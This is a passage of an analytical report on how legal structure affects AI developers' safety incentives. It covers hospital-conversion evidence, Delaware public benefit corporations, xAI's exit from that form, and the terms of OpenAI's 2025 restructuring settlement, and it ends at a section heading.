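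This weakens the case for treating the 2025 restructuring as the decisive change, but it supports the claim about incentives. Employees could hold those stakes only because OpenAI had moved its business into a company in 2019. The incentive may also affect staff at lower levels than it does in a hospital. An AI researcher who asks for a delay may reduce the value of their own shares, while a nurse who reports unsafe staffing usually has no large shareholding to lose.

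### Average effects and rare disasters

The health-care evidence is mixed. After converting, nursing homes cut registered nurses and dominant Blue Cross plans raised premiums, but the largest study of hospitals that converted in the 2000s found no increase in deaths. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, used changes in state conversion laws, which are less likely to reflect a hospital's financial troubles than its own decision to convert. They found that for-profit orientation reduced spending on emergency rooms and on Medicaid patients. Some of the burden moved to nearby nonprofit hospitals, which then had more emergency visits and higher emergency costs.

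These studies measure averages over thousands of patients, whereas the main worry about AI is rare, severe harm. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent. If pressure from investors doubled the yearly risk, the chance would rise to about 18 percent. In either case there would most likely be no disaster, and nobody could tell from the record that the risk had doubled. Health-care research therefore cannot show how much investor ownership raises the risk of an AI disaster, and a decade without one would not show that investor ownership is harmless.

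The theory behind the argument fits rare disasters better than the evidence does. An owner can lose no more than the company is worth, so the larger the possible harm, the smaller the share of it that the owner has a financial reason to prevent. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, gives tobacco, asbestos and opioids as examples of harmful products that companies sold for profit. He writes that shareholders often recover their whole investment and more from companies that never pay for all the damage they do.

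### What outsiders can see

Anyone can question a released AI model, which makes it easier to inspect than a hospital ward. Researchers can probe it for dangerous answers and publish what they find. But outsiders cannot learn from a released model which tests the developer skipped, how long staff had to run them, or what an unreleased model can do. *Amoral Drift* adds that some hazards may appear only years later, after a typical three-year share award has paid out.

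As a result, the public often depends on conflicting accounts from insiders. Rose Chan Loui told Chicago Booth Review in April 2025 that former employees had described OpenAI skipping safety protocols in its race to develop AGI. A month later, OpenAI's lawyers wrote of the company's "robust safety track record". Outsiders had no good way to check either statement.

Independent auditors could help, and some states have begun to provide for them. A Connecticut pilot scheme allows the state to approve up to five private bodies to certify AI developers. A certificate would help a developer in court without fully protecting it from liability. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, giving them a reason to be lenient.

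An organization's legal form can affect how much officials learn about it. *Testimony of Jill R. Horwitz* (2025) states that state officials had no legal power to demand transparency from the owners of Steward, the failed hospital chain, but would have had that power if Steward had been a nonprofit. By the time the facts came out, it was too late to save some of the hospitals. A conversion may therefore strengthen the incentive to hide problems and weaken the state's power to find them.

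### Who gets hurt, and who makes the rules

A hospital's failures mainly harm its patients, whereas an AI failure may harm people who never used the product. Strine mentions pedestrians near driverless cars and people whose likeness someone has faked. A business can be satisfied with a cheap, capable model while criminals use the same model to attack someone else.

Part of the usual case for nonprofits is weaker for AI developers. In Hansmann's theory, customers choose a nonprofit because they fear being cheated themselves. They have much less reason to pay extra for the safety of strangers, so an AI developer that spends heavily on it may get little in return from them. The danger of underspending on safety is therefore greater than in a hospital.

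Hospitals also face licensing, inspection and malpractice suits. AI developers face legal checks too, including the European Union's AI Act and, for OpenAI, several wrongful death suits, but the rules are newer and courts have had less time to apply them. This makes reassuring hospital results a weak guide to AI. If published scores and inspections stopped owners from cutting care in the 2000s, the finding of no harm may not hold in an industry with weaker checks.

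The bad results may not fully carry over to AI developers. Medicare's fixed payments let a hospital keep whatever it saved on each stay. Many AI customers, by contrast, are businesses that can test several models and switch, so a developer that cuts reliability may lose sales quickly. That risk helps protect customers against poor products but does little for third parties.

### Can safeguards make up for it?

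*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that people appointed to protect a mission can end up damaging it. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the contract of the brand's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever holdings. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent.

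Jesse Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. He told Fortune that the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman returned, they lost their seats, and safety-minded researchers left (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

Two cases provide little evidence. In both, the guardians took one drastic step against people who could override them or leave. The hospital conditions that worked best were much narrower, such as money in escrow or a building programme with a deadline. OpenAI's restructuring also has some specific terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions to the attorneys general, including a requirement that the company's directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions on safety and security. The signatories, who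 had campaigned against the original plan, still thought the outcome contrary to the charity's mission but called it "a substantial improvement".

### The cost of staying a charity

An AI developer that refuses investors' terms may fall behind its rivals, and then its good intentions would matter little. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. They said Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta up to $65 billion. Many potential investors had declined to fund OpenAI because of its structure. According to *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an earlier developer, DeepMind, also began with high ideals about safety, then ran short of money and sold itself to Google.

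Hospital researchers faced a similar problem, because some converting hospitals would otherwise have closed. But a closed hospital leaves its patients without care, whereas people who lose one AI developer can use another. The journalist Bethany McLean told Chicago Booth Review that OpenAI's disappearance would be "a blip" in the development of AGI. The public would lose whatever influence a careful developer has over the others, which nobody has measured.

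Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* and Chan Loui both reply that the charity's purpose never required it to win the race to AGI. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor who interviewed Chan Loui with McLean, gives another reply. He reasons that because the profit cap was already so generous, a charity's control could cost investors much only by stopping something profitable and harmful, which is when the public needs that control.

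Zingales draws his conclusion too quickly, because investors may also fear a board that acts unpredictably, as Unilever's shareholders discovered. But later events partly support him. OpenAI completed its restructuring with the charity still in control, so the investors it needed were willing to accept that, although the removal of the profit caps may have helped persuade them.

### Two developers and one decision

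Suppose two AI developers have the same staff, models and customers, but a charity owns one and investors own the other. Each has a new model that would earn $100 million a month, and each safety team asks for three more months of tests, so waiting costs $300 million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a flaw that the tests would catch. Without the tests, that flaw would do $1 trillion of damage to the public and destroy the developer, which is worth $100 billion. These figures are invented.

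Waiting spares the investors a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion, which is worth $100 million on average. That is less than the $300 million cost of waiting, so they release the model. The charity must also count the harm to the public, which averages $1 billion, so it waits.

Now suppose a rival is about to release a model with the same flaw, so waiting would prevent only a tenth of the public harm. The charity would now avoid $100 million in public harm and $100 million in risk to its own business by waiting. That $200 million total is less than the $300 million cost of waiting, so the charity releases the model too.

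A charity can therefore race just as a company can, even if it follows its purpose faithfully. Similarly, Horwitz testified that nonprofit hospitals are less likely to offer unprofitable services in areas where for-profit hospitals treat more patients. A charity that believes the public is safer when it leads may have a further reason to hurry. Zingales notes that someone who expects AGI to cure all diseases could think that reaching it a month earlier would save millions of lives, but he replies that OpenAI's charity had the narrower task of developing AI safely.

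The example also assumes that the charity's board understands the tests and acts on them. *Control Without Ownership*, a study of nonprofit hospitals, found that their boards had less industry expertise and weaker incentives than for-profit boards. A charity's board might release the flawed model because it did not understand the warning.

A law requiring every developer to run the tests would make them all wait, regardless of who owns them. Ordinary liability would not change the investors' decision, because they already stand to lose the whole company. Strine proposes making individual investors pay when a company cannot. They would then face an average loss of $1.1 billion, so they would wait even if a rival did not. Such a rule would probably also make it much harder to raise money for AI.

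### Outside regulation or legal form?

Strine is the clearest advocate of outside rules. He compares business to a football match with a poor referee, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. He would at first make companies liable for harm their AI causes even if they were not careless, and let them earn a defence once there are sound ways to prove that a system is safe. *Amoral Drift* reaches a similar conclusion and warns citizens who think AI is dangerous not to leave the problem to private arrangements. An article in Lawfare proposes an industry body under federal supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

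Others put more weight on legal form because they doubt that good rules will arrive in time. Chan Loui said in April 2025 that she did not think the necessary regulatory framework was in place. Not For Private Gain (2025) makes the legal case in most detail. Its signatories, who include Page Hedley, formerly of OpenAI, and Michael Dorff of UCLA Law, point out that attorneys general can enforce a charity's mission only through its board, so they lose power over the business if the board does. A charity's duty to its mission thus gives the state some authority over an AI developer without a new statute.

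An earlier version of this view appears in *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, where Leung argued that states were ill-equipped for the job. *Amoral Drift* builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Zingales, who observe that regulation can never make companies pay for all the harm they cause others. Some harm, such as pollution from burning coal, is also cheaper to prevent than to clean up. Yet Zingales concluded from OpenAI's case that private safeguards "all crumble in front of billions of dollars".

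The disagreement is partly about timing and partly about politics. Strine himself warns that companies spend heavily to weaken the rules that bind them. If they succeed, a developer's internal duties may be the only constraint left on it. But if those duties bind only one developer, competition can make them too expensive to keep. The Blue Cross plans that had to accept every applicant faced this problem.

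Industry-wide rules are a better answer to a race between developers than legal form, because they remove the advantage of skipping a test. Legal form matters more for decisions that no rule covers and for a developer far enough ahead to tolerate a delay. It also matters more now than it would under mature regulation, which is a reason to keep existing duties until something replaces them.

### Which lessons carry over

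The lessons about insiders' prices, vague promises and bargaining before a deal closes do not depend on medicine, so they apply strongly to AI developers. It also makes sense to track the resources an organisation puts into work that is hard to observe, as researchers did with registered nurses. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are the staff and computing power it gives to safety and the time it allows for testing before a release.

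The findings on how converted organizations behaved apply only weakly to AI developers. They make it plausible that investor ownership will reduce some safety work that outsiders cannot see, but they also show that conduct varied widely across owners and markets. Market power could increase or decrease the effect of investor ownership. Dominant insurers raised premiums most after converting, but a dominant AI developer is also best able to wait.

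The numerical estimates do not transfer to AI developers. The size of a risk from AI cannot be inferred from an increase in deaths among heart patients or in premiums in a concentrated insurance market. The usual remedy of paying the charity and freeing the business from its control does not transfer either, because money alone would not let a charity stop the release of a dangerous model.

Charitable-asset law applies to OpenAI through its Foundation but not to Anthropic, whose mission depends on its own charter, its trustees and the rules for all developers.

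## Public benefit corporations: what the form requires and who can enforce it

OpenAI and Anthropic both run their businesses through Delaware public benefit corporations. Maryland created the first American version of this form in 2010, and Delaware followed in 2013. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) counts 5,588 such corporations registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1 percent of all corporations formed there since the law took effect.

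### What Delaware's statute requires

A public benefit corporation must identify itself as one in its charter and name at least one specific public benefit. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, religious or technological, among other things. The law sets no standard for how specific the purpose must be, so most businesses could find one that qualifies.

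Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The statute gives no weights or order of priority, so a board can let the public benefit decide one question and give it very little weight on the next.

Under the statute, directors satisfy their duties when balancing these interests if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not alone create a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests is not treated as having acted in bad faith or disloyally. Charters often excuse directors from paying damages for failings short of bad faith or disloyalty, and that protection still applies.

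At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The board therefore judges the company's progress by standards it chooses itself. Delaware does not make companies publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although a charter can require both.

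Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) gives the example of a company whose stated purpose is to support a particular city's economy. If the company ignores that purpose, the city cannot take it to court.

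The $2 million rule makes a stock market listing important for enforcement. Chen and Mezzanotti put Anthropic's value in June 2026 at $965 billion, so 2 percent of its shares would have cost about $19 billion. After a listing, a modest pension fund or charity could qualify with $2 million of shares. But it would have little money to gain from suing because, as Dammann points out, neglecting the public benefit often costs shareholders nothing.

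Shareholders can also end the status if the board proposes a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares approve it. Since shareholders elect the directors, they can usually get a board that will propose one. Delaware has loosened its rules on changing status. In 2013 an ordinary company needed the approval of 90 percent of its shares to become a public benefit corporation. The state lowered this to two thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. The original act also gave shareholders who objected to certain changes appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair price for their shares. The current subchapter on public benefit corporations no longer contains these rights. Fisch and Solomon argue that the greater freedom to abandon the form raises the question of what value the statute provides, especially for listed companies.

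### A takeover bid

Being a public benefit corporation could have made a difference when Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis supposes that Twitter's directors did not trust Musk to own the public square. He thinks refusing the offer would still have breached their duties to shareholders, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered their distrust when deciding whether to accept.

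The difference is smaller in everyday decisions. Dammann notes that the board of an ordinary company can usually defend spending on workers or the environment by saying that the spending serves shareholders in the long run. That defence fails when a buyer offers cash for the whole company, because shareholders who are bought out will not share in its later gains.

Suppose a listed AI developer is worth $100 billion and a bidder offers $140 billion. The directors believe the bidder would disband the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. If the developer is a public benefit corporation, they may refuse the offer, provided they take advice, have no personal interest in the outcome, and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve. A shareholder who sued over the forgone $40 billion would probably lose.

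The same directors may also accept the offer, and the statute protects them equally if they do. Shareholders' financial interests are one of the three interests they must balance, and many sensible people would take the money. People whom an untested model might harm could not sue. A shareholder who bought $2 million of stock to defend the mission could sue, but would have to show that no sensible board would have accepted the offer.

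A refusal may not last either, because the bidder can appeal directly to the shareholders, who can elect directors willing to sell. If closing the safety team and dropping other public commitments would raise the company's value to $160 billion, the bidder can pay $140 billion and still gain $20 billion. Dammann warns that any public benefit corporation that gives up substantial profit becomes a target for buyers who can take control, end its public benefit status and resell it. This danger grows as the company spends more on its purpose.

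### Charities, certificates and mission statements

Other ways of declaring a purpose bind an organisation more tightly or more loosely than this form does.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Directors must use all its assets for the stated purpose | The attorney general, and sometimes a donor or trustee | A court must approve a new purpose |
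| Public benefit corporation | Directors must balance three interests | Shareholders with 2 percent, or $2 million of listed shares | A majority of shares approves a charter amendment |
| B Corp certification | The company meets a private body's standards when it applies | The private body, by refusing its seal | The company stops seeking it |
| Mission statement | Nothing, as a rule | Nobody, unless it misleads investors | Managers rewrite it |

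The first two rows differ most. A charity's directors must put its purpose first, while a public benefit corporation's directors may decide that profit matters more in a particular case. Not For Private Gain argued in May 2025 that attorneys general have no direct authority over such a decision, and that letting a charity elect the directors does not solve the problem. The directors, and anyone the charity replaces them with, must still balance the same three interests. A charter can give the purpose priority, as OpenAI Group's does for decisions on safety and security.

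Becoming a public benefit corporation therefore gives an ordinary company a new duty to the public, but a charity that moves its business into one loosens a duty it already had. Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* makes a related argument about OpenAI, that Delaware wrote the statute for businesses adding a purpose and that its mechanisms don't work as intended when an organisation that already has a mission uses the form to legitimise profit.

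People often confuse benefit corporations with B Corps, which are companies that B Lab, a private nonprofit, has certified as meeting its standards for social and environmental performance. Dammann found that 12 of the 19 public benefit corporations that had traded on a stock market by the end of 2023 were certified, either themselves or through a subsidiary. Certification gives customers some evidence of a company's past conduct, which the legal status does not, but it cannot commit the company to anything in future.

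A mission statement is even weaker. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but ABC News notes that the words were not legally binding.

### What researchers have found

Critics say the benefit corporation form thinly disguises ordinary profit-seeking. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) uses data to examine that charge. Research since the form began has covered reporting, investment and charters much better than conduct.

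Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefits Reports*, collected the reports of early benefit corporations and found that fewer than 10 percent complied with the reporting requirement. Many were new and may not have understood the rules, and the figure is over a decade old. Outsiders can't easily repeat this count for Delaware companies, because the law does not require them to show the statement to anyone but shareholders.

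There is no good data on how specific the companies' stated purposes are. Chen and Mezzanotti could not classify the purposes because Delaware's registration data omit them. Individual examples vary widely. Vital Farms, which sells eggs and butter, lists the ethical treatment of animals and an open supply chain, and an inspector could check both by visiting its farms. Anthropic commits in its charter to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and reasonable people could disagree for decades about whether it had done so.

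Investors have been willing to fund public benefit corporations. Among Delaware companies founded between 2013 and 2021, Chen and Mezzanotti found that 11.2 percent of public benefit corporations raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6 percent of other companies. The gap shrank to 2.9 percentage points when they compared companies founded in the same year and excluded those that had changed status. That is still a large advantage, because few startups raise any venture capital.

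Becoming a public benefit corporation may help founders find investors who share their aims. Funds with stated social goals were more likely than other funds to back these companies. When states stopped their public pension funds from considering such goals, venture investment in local public benefit corporations fell. Nearly 80 percent of the venture-backed companies that converted to the form did so after their first investment, when the investors could usually have vetoed the change.

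This weakens the claim that a company must drop its public duties to raise money, at least for startups. It is much weaker evidence that the duties change what companies do. Investors may accept the form because it rarely costs them anything, and the venture-backed benefit corporations in the study did at least as well as other companies when their investors sold. Dorff and colleagues concluded that benefit corporation status may be only a secondary factor in investors' decisions.

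Company charters give a better idea of how firmly founders meant to bind their successors. Dammann read the charters of all 19 listed public benefit corporations. Only four required more than a simple majority to give up that status. Of the other 15, 13 required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a rule. None of the 19 made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit.

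Nine of the companies had shares with unequal voting rights, which usually keep founders in control. Such shares can protect a purpose from outside investors, but only while the founders support it. Dammann also found that law firms with more experience of these listings tended to write stronger charters, and infers that some of the charters' weakness comes from inexperience.

He advises lawmakers to wait before tightening the rules, because 16 of the 19 companies had a supermajority rule, unequal voting rights or B Lab certification. That count is generous because certification covers only past conduct. Without certification, the count falls to 11 companies, most of which relied on founders' votes.

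*Not For Private Gain* reported in May 2025 that no published decision had ever enforced a Delaware company's public benefit. The absence of cases is poor evidence of good behaviour, because thousands of companies have adopted the form and the people with most reason to complain cannot sue. It may still be true that few companies neglect their purposes badly enough to provoke a lawsuit.

The best-known publicly traded benefit corporations have not yet tested the form much. Veeva Systems, a software developer, went public in 2013 as an ordinary company and converted in 2021, the year after Delaware reduced the required vote to a simple majority. Lemonade, an insurer, gives part of its revenue to social causes through its Giveback programme. The eyewear company Warby Parker is also a public benefit corporation. All three are much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Managers can budget for and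 advertise a donation programme like Lemonade's, so it is easier to keep than a promise to hold back a profitable product. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### How xAI left the form

Musk's company xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status in 2024. Fan and Nguyen write that xAI first adopted that structure out of concern about AI safety, as Anthropic did. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI, xAI had registered in Nevada with the stated purpose "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe". The institute adds that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, a power Delaware's attorney general lacks.

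On paper, then, the public had stronger protection at xAI than it would have had if the company had incorporated in Delaware. But a state's power to enforce a company's public purpose offers little protection if the company can remove that purpose.

The change also attracted little attention. In a May 2025 letter that Chen and Mezzanotti quote, Sam Altman defended OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation by saying that the form was standard at other labs such as Anthropic and xAI. The Future of Life Institute still listed xAI as a benefit corporation that July. If a rival's chief executive and a watchdog could miss the change for a year, customers and employees could easily miss it too.

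xAI is a weaker guide to what would happen at a listed company, which would have to put the amendment to a public vote. A private company under its founder's control needs far fewer people to agree. The episode also cannot show whether leaving the form changed xAI's conduct, because almost any AI research would have fitted its old purpose.

### AI Now's comparison of three developers

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) is the most direct attempt to test whether legal structure affects AI developers' conduct. The report, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI and the public interest, compares companies that make similar promises under different structures. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI has changed its form twice, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust.

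Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares these structures with each company's conduct. If the structures constrained conduct, the companies with stronger public duties should have given up money for their missions more often. She finds that all three companies favour their financial interests whenever these conflict with their missions, and she attributes this mainly to their need for capital. Anthropic, for example, reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

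Google is a useful comparison because its directors have no duty to balance profit against a public purpose. If OpenAI and Anthropic behave much as Google does, their legal form probably makes little difference. But three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same customers and staff. Nonprofit hospitals copied some habits of their for-profit rivals, and AI developers may also push each other towards the same conduct. In that case, their similar behavior would reflect strong competition, and it would remain unclear what Anthropic would have done without its public duties.

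The finding is also so broad that one clear case of a developer giving up a large sum for its mission would contradict it. Any such case may be hard to find, because outsiders seldom learn about products that a company delayed or never built.

In *Coming Soon* (2026), her announcement of the report, Lévesque expects that listing on the stock market would weaken these companies' incentive to put the mission first, but would also give campaigners new tools. These include shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies.

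Activist shareholders and securities law could both help enforce a company's public benefit commitments, in limited ways. Activists could buy enough shares to meet Delaware's $2 million threshold for suing, but investors who want higher profits can organise too, and they will usually own more shares. Securities law makes a company strictly liable for material misstatements in the registration statement for a public offering, so a false claim there about safety testing could be expensive. But that liability protects people who bought shares, and it gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's filing already leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

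A defender of the form could accept much of this but reply that Lévesque expects the form to do something it was never designed to do. It lets willing directors put the public first, and *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards which take the duty seriously will weigh all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. Chen and Mezzanotti similarly say that the form should be compared with an ordinary company, whose directors may risk a lawsuit for sacrificing profit, rather than with a perfect guarantee.

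This is a reasonable defence of having the form available, but even on this view the form cannot make reluctant directors act. Anthropic's founders seem to have seen the same limit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the public benefit corporation as a first step, to which the company added a trust with its own class of shares. How well a public benefit corporation protects its purpose depends largely on who chooses the directors, and at most such companies the ordinary shareholders choose them.

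## OpenAI: a charity that controls a company

The OpenAI Foundation, rather than the ordinary shareholders, chooses OpenAI Group's directors, on terms that OpenAI settled with two state attorneys general in October 2025. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the charity, dated 27 October. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Both agreed not to oppose the restructuring as long as OpenAI kept its commitments, but neither endorsed it. California's promise also depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information.

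### What OpenAI agreed to

In most matters, OpenAI Group's directors may balance profit against the mission, as at any public benefit corporation. On safety and security issues, however, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025) applies the same rule to every decision by members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum does not define "safety and security".

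The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and reviews how all of OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions that affect safety and security. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the Group's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. A September 2024 board resolution describes the committee's authority in more detail, but by September 2026 OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract.

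The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can remove them at any time. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell a material part of its assets or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be off the Group's board within a year.

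The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a material cut in the Foundation's own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

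The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both parties agree in writing, so a later attorney general could release OpenAI from its promises. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes about the memorandum.

### Class N shares

The Foundation holds two kinds of stock in the Group. Its common shares, which made up 26 percent of the total when the restructuring closed, give it a claim on the company's value. Its Class N shares give it the approval rights and the power to appoint directors, so it could sell all its common shares and still choose the board.

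The Group cannot dilute this control by issuing more Class N shares without the Foundation's approval. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up its shares. If it did, Attorney General Bonta's office would probably get notice, because control of the Group would change. The office could sue directors who were betraying the mission, but the memorandum gives it no veto.

If the Foundation sold its common shares, it would still lose some protection. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain pointed to a clause in the Group's charter that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each common share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90 percent of their own shares to reach two thirds of the total. If the Foundation had sold its stake, they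 would need only 67 percent. The Foundation would appoint the replacements, so shareholders could not install their own candidates, but they could still remove directors who put the mission first.

### The case for the settlement

Jennings, who represents the charity's beneficiaries under Delaware law, opened her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. She wanted the mission to come before the Group's profits, and the charity to keep control and get fair terms, including access to the Group's technology. The Group must supply the Foundation with the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree.

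Jennings said the resulting structure "requires primacy for safety and security". Bonta said in a statement from the California Attorney General's Office that the concessions ensured that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". The two officials gained a great deal compared with OpenAI's plan of December 2024, which would have ended the charity's control.

On its structure page, OpenAI claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It repeats that it needs capital, and it defends having nearly the same people on both boards by saying this avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together.

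Not For Private Gain conceded that officials might now watch OpenAI more closely in practice, because they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask about them. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected and noted that an attorney general can still enforce the Foundation directors' duty to the mission.

### The critics' case

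The deal looks worse when compared with the structure it replaced. Until 2025 the charity controlled the management of the whole business. Now it makes the final decisions on safety and security and chooses the directors, who may balance profit against the mission on everything else. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision where profit and the mission could conflict and the mission has no priority.

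The charity also lost its special claim over AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI. These restrictions left OpenAI free not to sell AGI at all if that would be better for humanity. Neither restriction survived. For these reasons, Not For Private Gain judged the outcome better than the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

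One promise that survived has little legal force. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made the Group adopt the Charter as its guide to the mission. But the commitment is not in the Group's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to bind the company.

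Campaigners also doubt that the officials based their decision on the law alone. Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter on the AI industry, reported that legal experts had consistently said OpenAI should have to prove that the restructuring advanced its mission. It noted that both attorneys general are elected and that OpenAI executives had privately discussed leaving California. The memorandum offers some support for this suspicion. Its opening passages emphasize the jobs and revenue OpenAI brings to California, and its first term concerns the location of the headquarters, which matters far more to Californians than to the rest of humanity.

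EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, has taken its complaint to the federal securities regulator. Two of its members, Bracy and Orson Aguilar, argue that people who buy OpenAI's shares may not realise that a charity can choose the company's board and is legally bound to put its mission above the share price. They want the regulator to pause the planned share offering or attach conditions until OpenAI explains this risk. Their argument implies that the settlement gave the Foundation some real control, since purely nominal control would pose no risk to investors.

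### Two boards, nearly the same people

When the restructuring closed, eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on the Group's board, so the power to dismiss the Group's directors belonged mostly to the people it was meant to discipline. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's for-profit operating company signed the memorandum for the charity, which also shows how closely the two organisations were joined.

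In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it made Paul Christiano a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer at the Group, according to the Foundation's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) mistakenly reported that he was joining both boards. Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests.

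Christiano's appointment met Delaware's requirement of two charity-only directors. California instead calls for at least one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to that role. Read literally, this means that a director who was on both boards in October 2025 should have left the Group's. If "current" means anyone in office when the year ended, Christiano qualifies. The point is minor, and an outsider with his expertise probably serves the mission better than a reshuffle would have. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, so the others can easily outvote him and Kolter. The two should have more influence on the committee because it is smaller.

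The memorandum requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent but lets the Group's board decide who qualifies. Obsolete questioned the independence of four of the original eight directors: Sam Altman, as an employee, and three who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work. If none of the four counts as independent, the board had no independent majority. Vélez and Vince also run companies that use OpenAI's products.

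The head of a bank that subscribes to ChatGPT has little personal reason to protect OpenAI's profits. Owning part of a supplier is a more serious tie. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published around the first anniversary of the deal, describes a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. Altman also had more than $2 billion in personal stakes across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

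The Group's new bylaws may protect Altman too. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a law professor who testified for Elon Musk found that dismissing the chief executive now takes two thirds of the Group's non-employee directors. Before October 2025, it took a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The Group has eight such directors, so any three could block his dismissal. The Foundation could replace those three, but only if directors who sit on both boards were willing to vote out their colleagues.

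### The safety committee at work

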